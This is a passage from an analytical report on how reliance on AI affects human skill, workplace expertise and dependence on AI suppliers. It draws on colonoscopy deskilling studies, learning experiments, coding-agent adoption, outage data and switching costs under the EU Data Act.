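The objection about secondary outcomes is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which almost exactly matches the relative fall in the main result. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance because the number varies a lot between patients. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. So if the doctors missed more growths, these were probably mostly the less dangerous kind,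 although advanced adenomas are so rare that a sizeable change could have gone undetected.

### Lost skill or less attention

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In the months after AI arrived, they did 734 colonoscopies with it and 648 without it, so they still had plenty of unaided practice. Skills built over decades seem unlikely to fade in three months under those conditions. More likely, the doctors had got used to waiting for the system to mark a spot and searched less actively when it was off. In support of this, an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when they used AI.

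In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as deciding which growths matter. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals make sure doctors can still cope when the AI fails.

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. They also noted that many trials of AI in colonoscopy compare examinations with and without it, and that these trials will exaggerate the benefit if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it.

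Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28% of patients. AI raises this to 30%, but regular use lowers their unaided rate to 22%. A trial with these doctors once they were regular users would show a benefit of eight points, although introducing AI gained only two. A hospital that then withdrew the AI would lose eight points, at least at first. That is four times the original gain, and the first test for a ratchet is whether the loss from going back grows in this way. How long the unaided rate stays below 28% depends on whether the doctors have lost skill or only attention.

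### What happened when Norwegian doctors gave up AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of five millimetres or more.

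| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps more often after having AI than before, and three found them less often.

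Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible, but nobody observed it. The Norwegian doctors always worked with AI during the middle phase, so there is no record of whether their unaided performance fell and then recovered.

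There are other possible explanations for the difference. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may have ignored it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by using a tool they don't rely on. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than five millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, so normal progress could have hidden some harm from AI. The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%.

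A third colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use, though many other things could have affected the doctors' skill over such a long period. Sánchez's 2026 review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treated the Polish result as a signal that still needs testing and found no other direct evidence that doctors lose unaided skill. So there is decent evidence that experienced professionals sometimes do worse on days when their AI is off, but very little evidence that the decline lasts.

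### Learning a new skill with AI

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people acquire an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, and that studying finished work is no substitute. If so, an assistant that does the attempting and revising would leave the learner with a good result but little of the ability to produce it.

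*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about four points lower out of 27, a difference Shen and Tamkin report as 17%, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

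The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, so they had practised debugging more. Debugging is also the skill people need most when they check code written by AI.

More than half of the participants had been writing code for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. Programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so never-skilling is not only a problem for beginners. An experienced programmer who learns each new tool through AI may gradually end up with many tools they don't understand.

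### Giving up sooner

The largest experiments used simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half, chosen at random, practised with an AI assistant that already had the answers, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a similar experiment on fractions with 704 people in Britain, but their assistant gave only general guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the complete answer.

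| Experiment | People compared | Correct without AI, after practising with it | Correct without AI, after practising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |
| Maier and colleagues, fractions | 283 | 62% | 65% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is almost certainly too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could meet this requirement by copying. As a result, the exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI and only 6 of 191 from the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second version, the researchers selected people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six points. The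 three-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, but that experiment was too imprecise to rule out a six-point gap.

People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for people who had not used it. In the first fractions experiment, the rates were 20% and 11%, but in the improved version the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

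These results can't show deskilling in the usual sense, since adults don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The gap probably comes partly from missed practice, because the comparison group had just solved a series of problems on their own. A temporary drop in effort may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same amount and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Participants therefore lost nothing by skipping a question, whereas employees would have to explain to someone why they gave up so easily.

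A third experiment did pay people for correct answers. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 graduates solve logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five clues. Everyone worked alone at first. Then, for 20 minutes, some could buy hints from a simulated AI assistant, at either a low or a high price, before everyone worked alone again. Each hint revealed the correct place of one object.

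In the last phase, people who had been able to buy cheap hints were just as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for those who never had AI. All three groups had improved since the start. The group with cheap hints improved by 1.32 correct objects per minute and the group without AI by 1.95, although the evidence for this difference is weak. AI seems to have slowed learning here without stopping it.

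### Asking for answers and asking for help

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they have it. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had practised without AI. The programmers who had only asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% on the quiz, while those who had let it write everything scored 39%. The first group spent about 22 minutes on the task, only two or three minutes longer than the second.

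People chose these approaches themselves, though, so the differences may partly reflect who they were. In the fractions experiment, people who had access to AI but never used it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no AI. Ignoring an assistant can't make anyone better at fractions, so these people must have been unusually able or determined. The groups of programmers were also very small, with seven people who asked only about concepts and four who delegated everything.

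The puzzle experiment has the same limitation. The share of time people spent thinking before their first request for a hint weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints they bought did not. Someone can apparently ask for a lot of help and still learn, provided they think about the problem first.

AI doesn't seem to have harmed the inexperienced doctors in Norway, perhaps because a system that marks a suspicious spot still leaves the doctor to steer the camera, examine the growth and decide what it is. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even report that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though the study followed only six doctors. By contrast, an assistant that writes the whole contract or program leaves the learner much less to do.

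### Does weaker skill lead to more reliance?

Skill loss becomes self-reinforcing only if people who use AI practise less, get worse at working alone, become worse at checking the AI's output as a result, and so hand over more work. The experiments support the first two steps, at least over periods of up to an hour and for people who ask for complete answers. There is much less evidence for the last two.

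The best evidence on whether skill loss makes people worse at checking AI output is the low debugging score of the programmers who learned with AI. But that score comes from a quiz, and nobody tested how many errors they would miss in AI code during a real job. Good checking also takes more than skill. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI. In a survey of 319 office workers cited by Margondai and colleagues, people who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. If skilled people often fail to check properly, losing some skill may matter less than expected.

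Maier and colleagues found suggestive evidence for the last step. People with less confidence in their ability to do fractions without AI asked for complete answers more often. Among people who had not received feedback on their AI use, those who asked for the answer to one problem asked for the answer to the next about 70% of the time. A self-reinforcing habit would produce both patterns, but they would also appear if some people were weaker at fractions or keener to finish. Most of the variation in how often people asked for answers came from lasting differences between them, which were there from the start.

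Liu and colleagues propose, but did not test, a mechanism that would make reliance self-reinforcing. People get used to AI finishing tasks in seconds, so doing the work themselves begins to feel slow and tiring, and they are more likely to ask the AI next time. Another possibility is that people who miss more of an AI system's errors will believe it makes fewer, and so have reason to trust it with more work. That is also untested, and the effect would end as soon as a customer or colleague found the errors.

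A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether weaker skills make people rely more on AI. Half of a group of programmers would learn a new tool with AI, and the other half would learn it without AI. A month later, everyone would get the same AI assistant and a new job, with mistakes planted in the assistant's code. If the people who had learned with AI caught fewer mistakes and also delegated more, their weaker skill would be increasing their reliance even though everyone had the same AI.

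An employer might not notice that its workers have lost skills until they try to work without AI again. In the puzzle experiment, people did worse without AI than their results with it suggested. A manager who sees only finished work may therefore think that a team is becoming more skilled when it is becoming more dependent on AI. In other cases, workers never had the skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which non-technical consultants could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it.

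### Whether people recover

None of these studies measured a drop in skill and then followed people as they went back to practising. The experiments on programming, fractions, reading and puzzles all tested people in the same session in which they had used AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects would last for hours or days. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui in which university students who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting disadvantage, but that trial measured how well students remembered what they had studied, not whether further practice would help them catch up.

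A study combining the two colonoscopy designs would show how quickly doctors regain their unaided skill. Doctors would work without AI on some days while still using it on others, as in Poland, and would then give it up completely, as in Norway. If their detection rate fell and then returned to normal within a few weeks, hospitals could go back to unaided work with little harm to patients. If recovery took a year, doctors would miss growths in many patients in the meantime, and hospitals would be reluctant to switch the AI off. Pilots, whose work came to rely on automation much earlier, offer some evidence on how quickly unused skills fade.

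### Ways to keep people in practice

The most promising remedy so far is to show people how they are using AI. Maier and colleagues gave some participants a short message after each practice problem, describing how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding next time. It did not tell them to use AI less. The message roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. On the final test, people who had received it got about 66% right, compared with 60% of those who had AI without the message. Their scores were about the same as those of people who had practised alone. The statistical evidence is only just strong enough to support these findings, and nobody knows whether people would still read such messages after a month.

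Under a points system, participants could earn ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only one if they had asked for the complete answer. They used the assistant less often overall but did no better on the final test, perhaps because they avoided the helpful kind of assistance along with the harmful kind. An employer that simply rewards staff for using less AI could have the same problem.

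Another option is an assistant that gives hints instead of complete answers. In an experiment with high-school students by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor program of this kind prevented much of the harm that ordinary ChatGPT did to later exam results. However, such limits can discourage weaker students, and people can get around them by opening an unrestricted assistant in another browser tab. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it despite strict warnings.

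For professionals, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to track results with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a drop in unaided performance before the AI failed. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI almost half the time, and their unaided detection rate still seems to have fallen. If the cause was inattention, AI-free days may have to come in longer blocks, or doctors may need a reminder that the AI won't prompt them.

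Practice without AI also has drawbacks. If the AI does find more growths, patients examined on the AI-free days get worse care, which is a good reason to use simulators. In an office, the drawback is mostly lost time. A law firm could ask each lawyer to draft one contract a month alone and then compare it with the model's version, but it would lose a few hours of paid work, and a competitor that skipped the exercise would look more efficient for years.

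## Redesigned workflows and lost in-house expertise

A company can lose the ability to do a job even if all its employees stay as skilled as before. Much of that ability depends on how employees work together, including who checks whose work and who remembers why an odd rule exists. If the company reorganizes this work around AI, going back means reorganizing it again, perhaps after the people who understood the old system have left.

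### How an optional aid becomes a built-in step

Suppose six people maintain the program an insurer uses to pay claims. When a clerk reports a fault, a programmer finds the cause and writes a fix, a colleague reviews it, a tester tries it out, and someone releases it by following a written checklist.

At first, programmers ask a chatbot only when they get stuck. If the chatbot disappeared, the team would be slightly slower.

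A year later, an AI agent drafts a fix for every fault report. The agent also writes tests, so the insurer merges the programmers' and testers' jobs and doesn't replace two people who leave. The team writes the agent an instruction file describing how the program is organised and which rules to follow. Going back would now mean hiring two people, but the remaining four still know the program well and could train them.

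Going back to maintaining the program by hand takes much longer once the agent produces more than the team can read. If the agent makes 120 changes a month and the team can read 80, the program will contain 480 unread changes after a year. At an hour each, one programmer would need about three months to read them before the team could safely work without the agent, and each further year would add another three months. The release checklist would also be out of date, because the agent doesn't use it and so nobody has updated it.

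Leaving code unread could make a team increasingly reliant on its agent. A programmer who has to change that code must study it first, while the agent can start immediately. This gives the team a reason to assign the change to the agent, even if the agent is no better than it was a year ago. A serious failure might break the cycle by convincing the insurer to slow the agent to a pace that people can follow.

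### How far firms have gone

Fortune (2026) reports that many engineers say they have stopped writing code and only direct AI. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* describes developers whose employers require them to use it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public code, found that projects had begun to include instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which had not existed before.

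*Agentic Much?* (2026) found that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, showed traces of coding agents by February 2026. Most of these projects adopted agents between March and October 2025. Agents made more than 5% of the commits (saved changes to the code) in a sizeable share of projects, and more than 20% in some. But METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at only about 4%. These counts miss code that people paste in from a chatbot, and they are weak evidence about private code such as the insurer's.

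Firms in general seem to have changed less. The Census Bureau's figures on AI diffusion imply that, around the start of 2026, only about 6% of US firms used AI for more than helping people with their tasks. This suggests that few firms had given AI a whole step of a process, but it isn't a direct measure of redesign, because a firm can also reorganise around AI that only assists people.

Where firms do use agents heavily, reviewers may struggle to keep up. Monthly commits on GitHub grew from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion by August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. The number of people who can review code can't have doubled in four months. Many commits are trivial or never had a reviewer, so this doesn't show how much important code goes unread. Still, it suggests that the advice in The Next Web, to review all AI code as if a junior developer had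 written it, would be hard to follow. At Anthropic, reading what one engineer's agents produce in a week would take more than a week.

There is some sign that failures could curb reliance on language models. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer attributes serious incidents at Amazon to reliance on AI agents, and a company that depends on reliability has good reason to respond.

There is little good evidence on how well developers understand the AI-written code they maintain. The only evidence Margondai and colleagues found on skill loss in software was industry usage data and developers' own reports. The programmers who learned a new library with AI did worse on debugging questions, but they had worked with the code for less than an hour. In an early study by Kabir and colleagues, cited in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), 52% of ChatGPT's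 answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Those rates are out of date because current models make far fewer errors, but the study still shows that people can accept plausible code without understanding it.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

The most direct way to measure dependence on AI is to take it away, as happened in Italy when the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. The service returned four weeks later.

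When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, software releases by Italian GitHub users who listed an organisation fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported this as a fall in developers' output, which seemed to show heavy dependence. But the fall was limited to releases by this group, and total activity did not fall significantly. About 2.4% of users published a release on a given day, so the drop was roughly 1.2 percentage points.

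In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with an analysis of more than 36,000 users. This time they found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, although those developers did slightly less of the routine work, such as resolving reported faults. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

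A longer comparison, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, commits and proposed changes, by 6.4%. It also cut the number of new programming languages developers took up by 8.4%. Less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 result. The first few days may be misleading, since someone can finish work already in progress without help and then get stuck on the next task.

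Italy's block on ChatGPT had a modest effect, and many developers had other options. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, still worked there. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose after the block, although Bonabi and colleagues concluded that workarounds had little effect on their results. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few companies could have reorganised their work around it, and the block shows only what happens when people lose an optional aid.

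### Outages in 2025 and 2026

More recent outages have a much greater effect on people who rely on AI. After a brief Claude outage in February 2026, a start-up founder claimed, without having measured it, that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, did measure an effect, in an unusual line of work. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, automated programs compete to profit from small price differences and similar opportunities. The blockchain records every new trading program and every trade, so researchers can see whether an outage stops people from writing software, stops their existing software from running, or both. Wu combined these records with a list of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. The table shows how many operators released a new trading program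 around an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, relative to a normal level of 1.

| Day | Operators releasing a program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Releases fell by about a third on the day of the outage and again two days later. According to Wu, the second dip occurred because the outage also interrupted programs at an earlier stage, which were due for release later that week. Wu describes the third day as a rebound, but the figure is also consistent with a normal day. Releases over the four days were about 15% below normal, so operators had not caught up by then.

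The same operators released other kinds of contract at close to the normal rate, which makes it less likely that a general disruption kept them from working. Adjusting for failures at cloud providers didn't change the result. The pattern was weaker on Base, a second blockchain, where 12% fewer operators released programs two days after an outage.

Programs that were already running kept working, and trading stayed at 99% of its normal level. Trading programs have to act within milliseconds, which is too fast to consult a language model. The insurer's program would also keep paying claims during an outage if AI had only helped to write it, but payments would stop if the program sent each claim to a model for a decision.

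It is hard to tell from an outage whether people *can't* work without AI. If the tool will be back by evening, even a programmer who could do the job by hand has reason to wait. During one Claude outage, a developer switched to non-coding tasks because coding by hand might have been slower, according to Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Ethereum's records don't show whether operators waited, switched to another model or wrote the code themselves.

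Users cannot always switch to another provider during an outage. On 3 September 2026, failures at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour and also affected the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Disruptions have also become more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites a count by the network analysis company Ookla, in which days of major disruption across four AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. But most interruptions are short. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT was available 99.64% of the time over 90 days, which means about eight hours of downtime.

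Some workers lose little when AI fails. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages. They may have learned from the assistant, because it suggested replies that they could read and adapt. A programmer who never reads the agent's code has less chance to learn from it.

### Four days without language models

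Longer withdrawals show more about how people cope. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to stop using them for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and an English teacher.

Some participants coped by postponing tasks until the study was over or dropping them altogether, and some accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime because finding teaching materials took so much longer. Participants were reluctant to ask other people for help, although some who did found it more useful than AI. Several also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

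Two participants described something closer to real dependence. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. She had little interest in learning because ChatGPT helped her so well.

The study had no comparison group and didn't measure output, and Oh and colleagues deliberately chose people who relied heavily on AI. Still, the study suggests that even the student's attitude to learning had adapted to having AI, which could make going back harder the longer she uses it.

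### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR ran into the same reluctance when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming. In early 2025 it had found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with 57 developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly chose which of those tasks they could use AI on.

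Many developers no longer wanted to take that chance, and a larger share than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

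This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, plus two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

The ten developers who had also been in the first study took 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less, but both results could be due to chance. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the true time saving is probably larger.

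METR's account is more cautious than The Next Web's description of developers who "refuse to work without AI". METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It also says the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks.

Someone may refuse to do a task by hand without having lost the ability to do it. One developer in METR's study avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If those tasks would also have taken 20 hours in 2022, working without AI hasn't become harder, and the developer just has a much faster alternative. For reliance to be self-reinforcing in this way, the same task would have to take longer by hand now than it did in 2022, perhaps because the developer is out of practice or no longer knows the code. METR compared work with and without AI during the same months,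 so its results can't show whether this has happened.

The recruitment problem also makes dependence harder to detect. If the people who rely on AI most won't work without it, researchers can't find out how well they would do. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Similarly, once nobody at a company does a job without AI, the employer can only guess how much going back would cost.

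### Does AI hide lost knowledge or recover it?

In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that polished output can hide a company's continuing need for skilled staff. Managers see code that looks finished and conclude that AI has replaced the skills needed to produce it. They hire fewer people, so less knowledge passes from experienced staff to new ones. The company notices the loss only when something unusual breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to fix it.

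Rohde offers no new data, but METR's first experiment gives the argument some support. Developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. They also said it overlooked things they knew about their own projects, such as the need to stay compatible with older versions. If experts can misjudge AI's contribution to their own work, a manager who sees only the result could easily do the same.

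But that experiment used models from early 2025, and later ones are much better. An agent that can diagnose unusual failures by itself would leave less for skilled staff to do. Rohde also cites DORA, a research programme on software teams, which found that AI tends to amplify a team's existing habits, so a team that already tests carefully and records its decisions may lose much less than a careless one.

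AI can also help a company recover knowledge it has lost. An agent can read an entire program, explain what each part does and write the missing documentation. The closest evidence comes from the Italian block, where Bonabi and colleagues found that language models helped developers most with programming languages that were complex, poorly documented or changing quickly. But those languages are public, so a model may have learned about them from code and discussions elsewhere, and no such material exists for an insurer's private program.

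The reason for a rule is harder to recover than the rule. Suppose the insurer's program holds certain payments for three days because of a dispute with a bank in 2014. An agent can find the delay in the code, but if the only person who knew the reason has retired, the agent may treat the delay as a bug and remove it. A newly hired programmer might do the same. Companies lost this kind of knowledge long before AI, whenever someone left without writing it down.

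Agents may even help preserve expertise, because to write an instruction file, a team has to put down rules that colleagues used to pass on in conversation. The file will help people later only if it also records the reasons for the rules. Before its experienced staff retire, the insurer could test its written record by asking a newcomer to explain part of the program from that record alone, then having one of those staff check the explanation.

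## The cost of changing AI suppliers

The insurer whose programmers rely on a coding agent depends on AI, and it may also depend on the company that sells the agent. Reducing its dependence on that company can increase its dependence on AI. If the insurer can replace its supplier within a week, the supplier can't easily raise prices or impose bad terms, which removes one of the ways people lose power through dependence. But the insurer then has less reason to keep programmers who can work without AI, because a second supplier can cover for the first (unless both fail at once, as several suppliers did in September 2026).

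### When it pays to switch

A firm gains by switching when the savings from the new supplier, discounted because later money is worth less than money today, exceed the one-off switching cost. If S is the yearly saving, r the discount rate, n the number of years the saving lasts and C the switching cost, the firm should move when:

S ÷ (1 + r) + S ÷ (1 + r)² + … + S ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ > C

Suppose a rival offers the insurer an equally good agent for $100,000 a year less. The insurer expects the saving to last three years and discounts at 10% a year, so the saving is worth about $249,000 today. These are its invented costs of moving:

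| Part of the switching cost | Invented cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and tests tuned to the old model | $90,000 |
| Rebuilding connectors to the insurer's other software | $50,000 |
| Moving stored data and the agent's memory | $40,000 |
| Slower work while staff change their habits | $30,000 |
| Paying out the rest of the old contract | $30,000 |
| Getting security approval for the new supplier | $40,000 |
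| Total | $280,000 |

The insurer stays with its present supplier because moving would cost $31,000 more than it would save. The supplier could charge up to about $113,000 a year more than the rival before leaving became worthwhile. That premium can grow as the agent stores more about the insurer's program, because its memory then takes more work to move. Each extra $40,000 of such work lets the supplier charge about $16,000 a year more.

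The result depends on how long the saving lasts. If the insurer expects its present supplier to match the rival's price within a year, the saving is worth only $91,000. When prices and models change every few months, a firm may therefore keep its supplier even though a cheaper offer is always available.

Switching to a rival's agent that costs $100,000 a year less does not make human work cheaper. If doing the job without AI would cost the insurer $500,000 a year more than using its current agent, it would cost $600,000 more than using the rival's.

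### How often firms switch

Firms seem to add suppliers much more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), which takes its figures from other surveys, reports that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year. Over roughly the same period, the share of large companies using models from three or more families rose from 68% to 81%. The paper concludes that using several suppliers is a lasting arrangement rather than a phase before the market settles on one.

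Some of the largest buyers have paid to build systems that can switch between AI suppliers, an expense few firms could afford. JPMorgan built its staff portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could move between outside models. Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

A firm with three AI suppliers may still depend on just one for each job. It might use one model for code, another for customer emails and a third because it came with the office software, and be stuck with each. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that many business customers depend on a single provider in this way, even though the market has several.

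Usage data show more switching, but they come from customers who can switch unusually easily. OpenRouter sells developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so they can change model without signing a new contract or building a new connector. It also profits when developers want more than one model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once, and that new models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) conducted with OpenRouter, found that no single model dominated and that price alone explained little about which models people used.

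By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories were receiving 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Total use of those models was still rising, so customers may have kept difficult work on them and sent new, simpler work to cheaper models. Some firms switch completely. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

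The same paper cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. It treats this as evidence that customers pay extra for reliability, for integration with their software, and to avoid the cost of switching. Only the last reason clearly reflects a switching cost, since a customer who pays more for a reliable service may just be getting a better one.

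Individuals move between AI assistants more freely. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with a tech-savvy sample, 82.4% of 170 active users reported using at least two. This is weak evidence about the insurer, because a person with two chat apps doesn't have to rebuild connectors or convince a security department.

### What makes switching easier or harder

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way of connecting models to outside software and data. A connector built to this standard can in principle work with any supplier's model. If that cut the insurer's connector bill from $50,000 to $15,000, the total would fall to $245,000 and switching would narrowly pay for itself. Firms can also put a routing program between their own software and the models, so that they only have to change the connection in one place.

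But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the applications people use to reach a model still handle logins and model choice differently. Stored memory and data hosted by the supplier are even harder to move. The paper argues that these obstacles can grow even as the price of using a model falls, because suppliers that earn less from the model itself have more to gain from controlling the applications, memory and data around it.

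Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, protect customers in a different way. A firm can run such a model on its own or rented machines and keep using it if the developer withdraws it or goes bankrupt. These models also help customers who never switch. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* reports that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price, and that Chinese suppliers then set their own prices with DeepSeek's in mind.

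Coding agents may also reduce the work of switching, since they can rewrite connectors, adapt prompts and run the old tests on a new model. If this halved the insurer's first two costs, the total would be $210,000 and the insurer would switch, but it would end up with even more code that its programmers hadn't written.

Bundling discourages firms from switching suppliers. Microsoft and Google sell AI with the office software that many firms already use, so a rival's tool has to be worth paying for in addition to the one staff already have. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, this effect is stronger for office software than for direct access to models. Long spending commitments also discourage switching, because the firm must keep paying the old supplier whether or not it uses the service.

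Suppliers can also compete with their own customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* models a company that sells software developers access to its language model while offering a rival application. Such a company may gain by treating those developers worse, and a developer who has built a product around one language model's features can't easily leave. The paper's basic analysis assumes only one supplier, so the danger is smaller where developers can freely switch to another language model.

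### What the EU Data Act covers

The European Union has tried to lower some of these costs through the Data Act, whose rules on switching between cloud services have applied since 12 September 2025. The rules cover rented computing power, platforms for building software, and finished software that customers use over the internet. They could well cover a hosted business assistant, though coverage of any AI product depends on how the supplier delivers it.

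Under these rules, a customer must be able to leave with no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days isn't technically feasible. The customer can move its data to another provider or to its own servers, including both the data it put in and the data its use of the service generated. The provider may charge no more than the move costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for switching at all.

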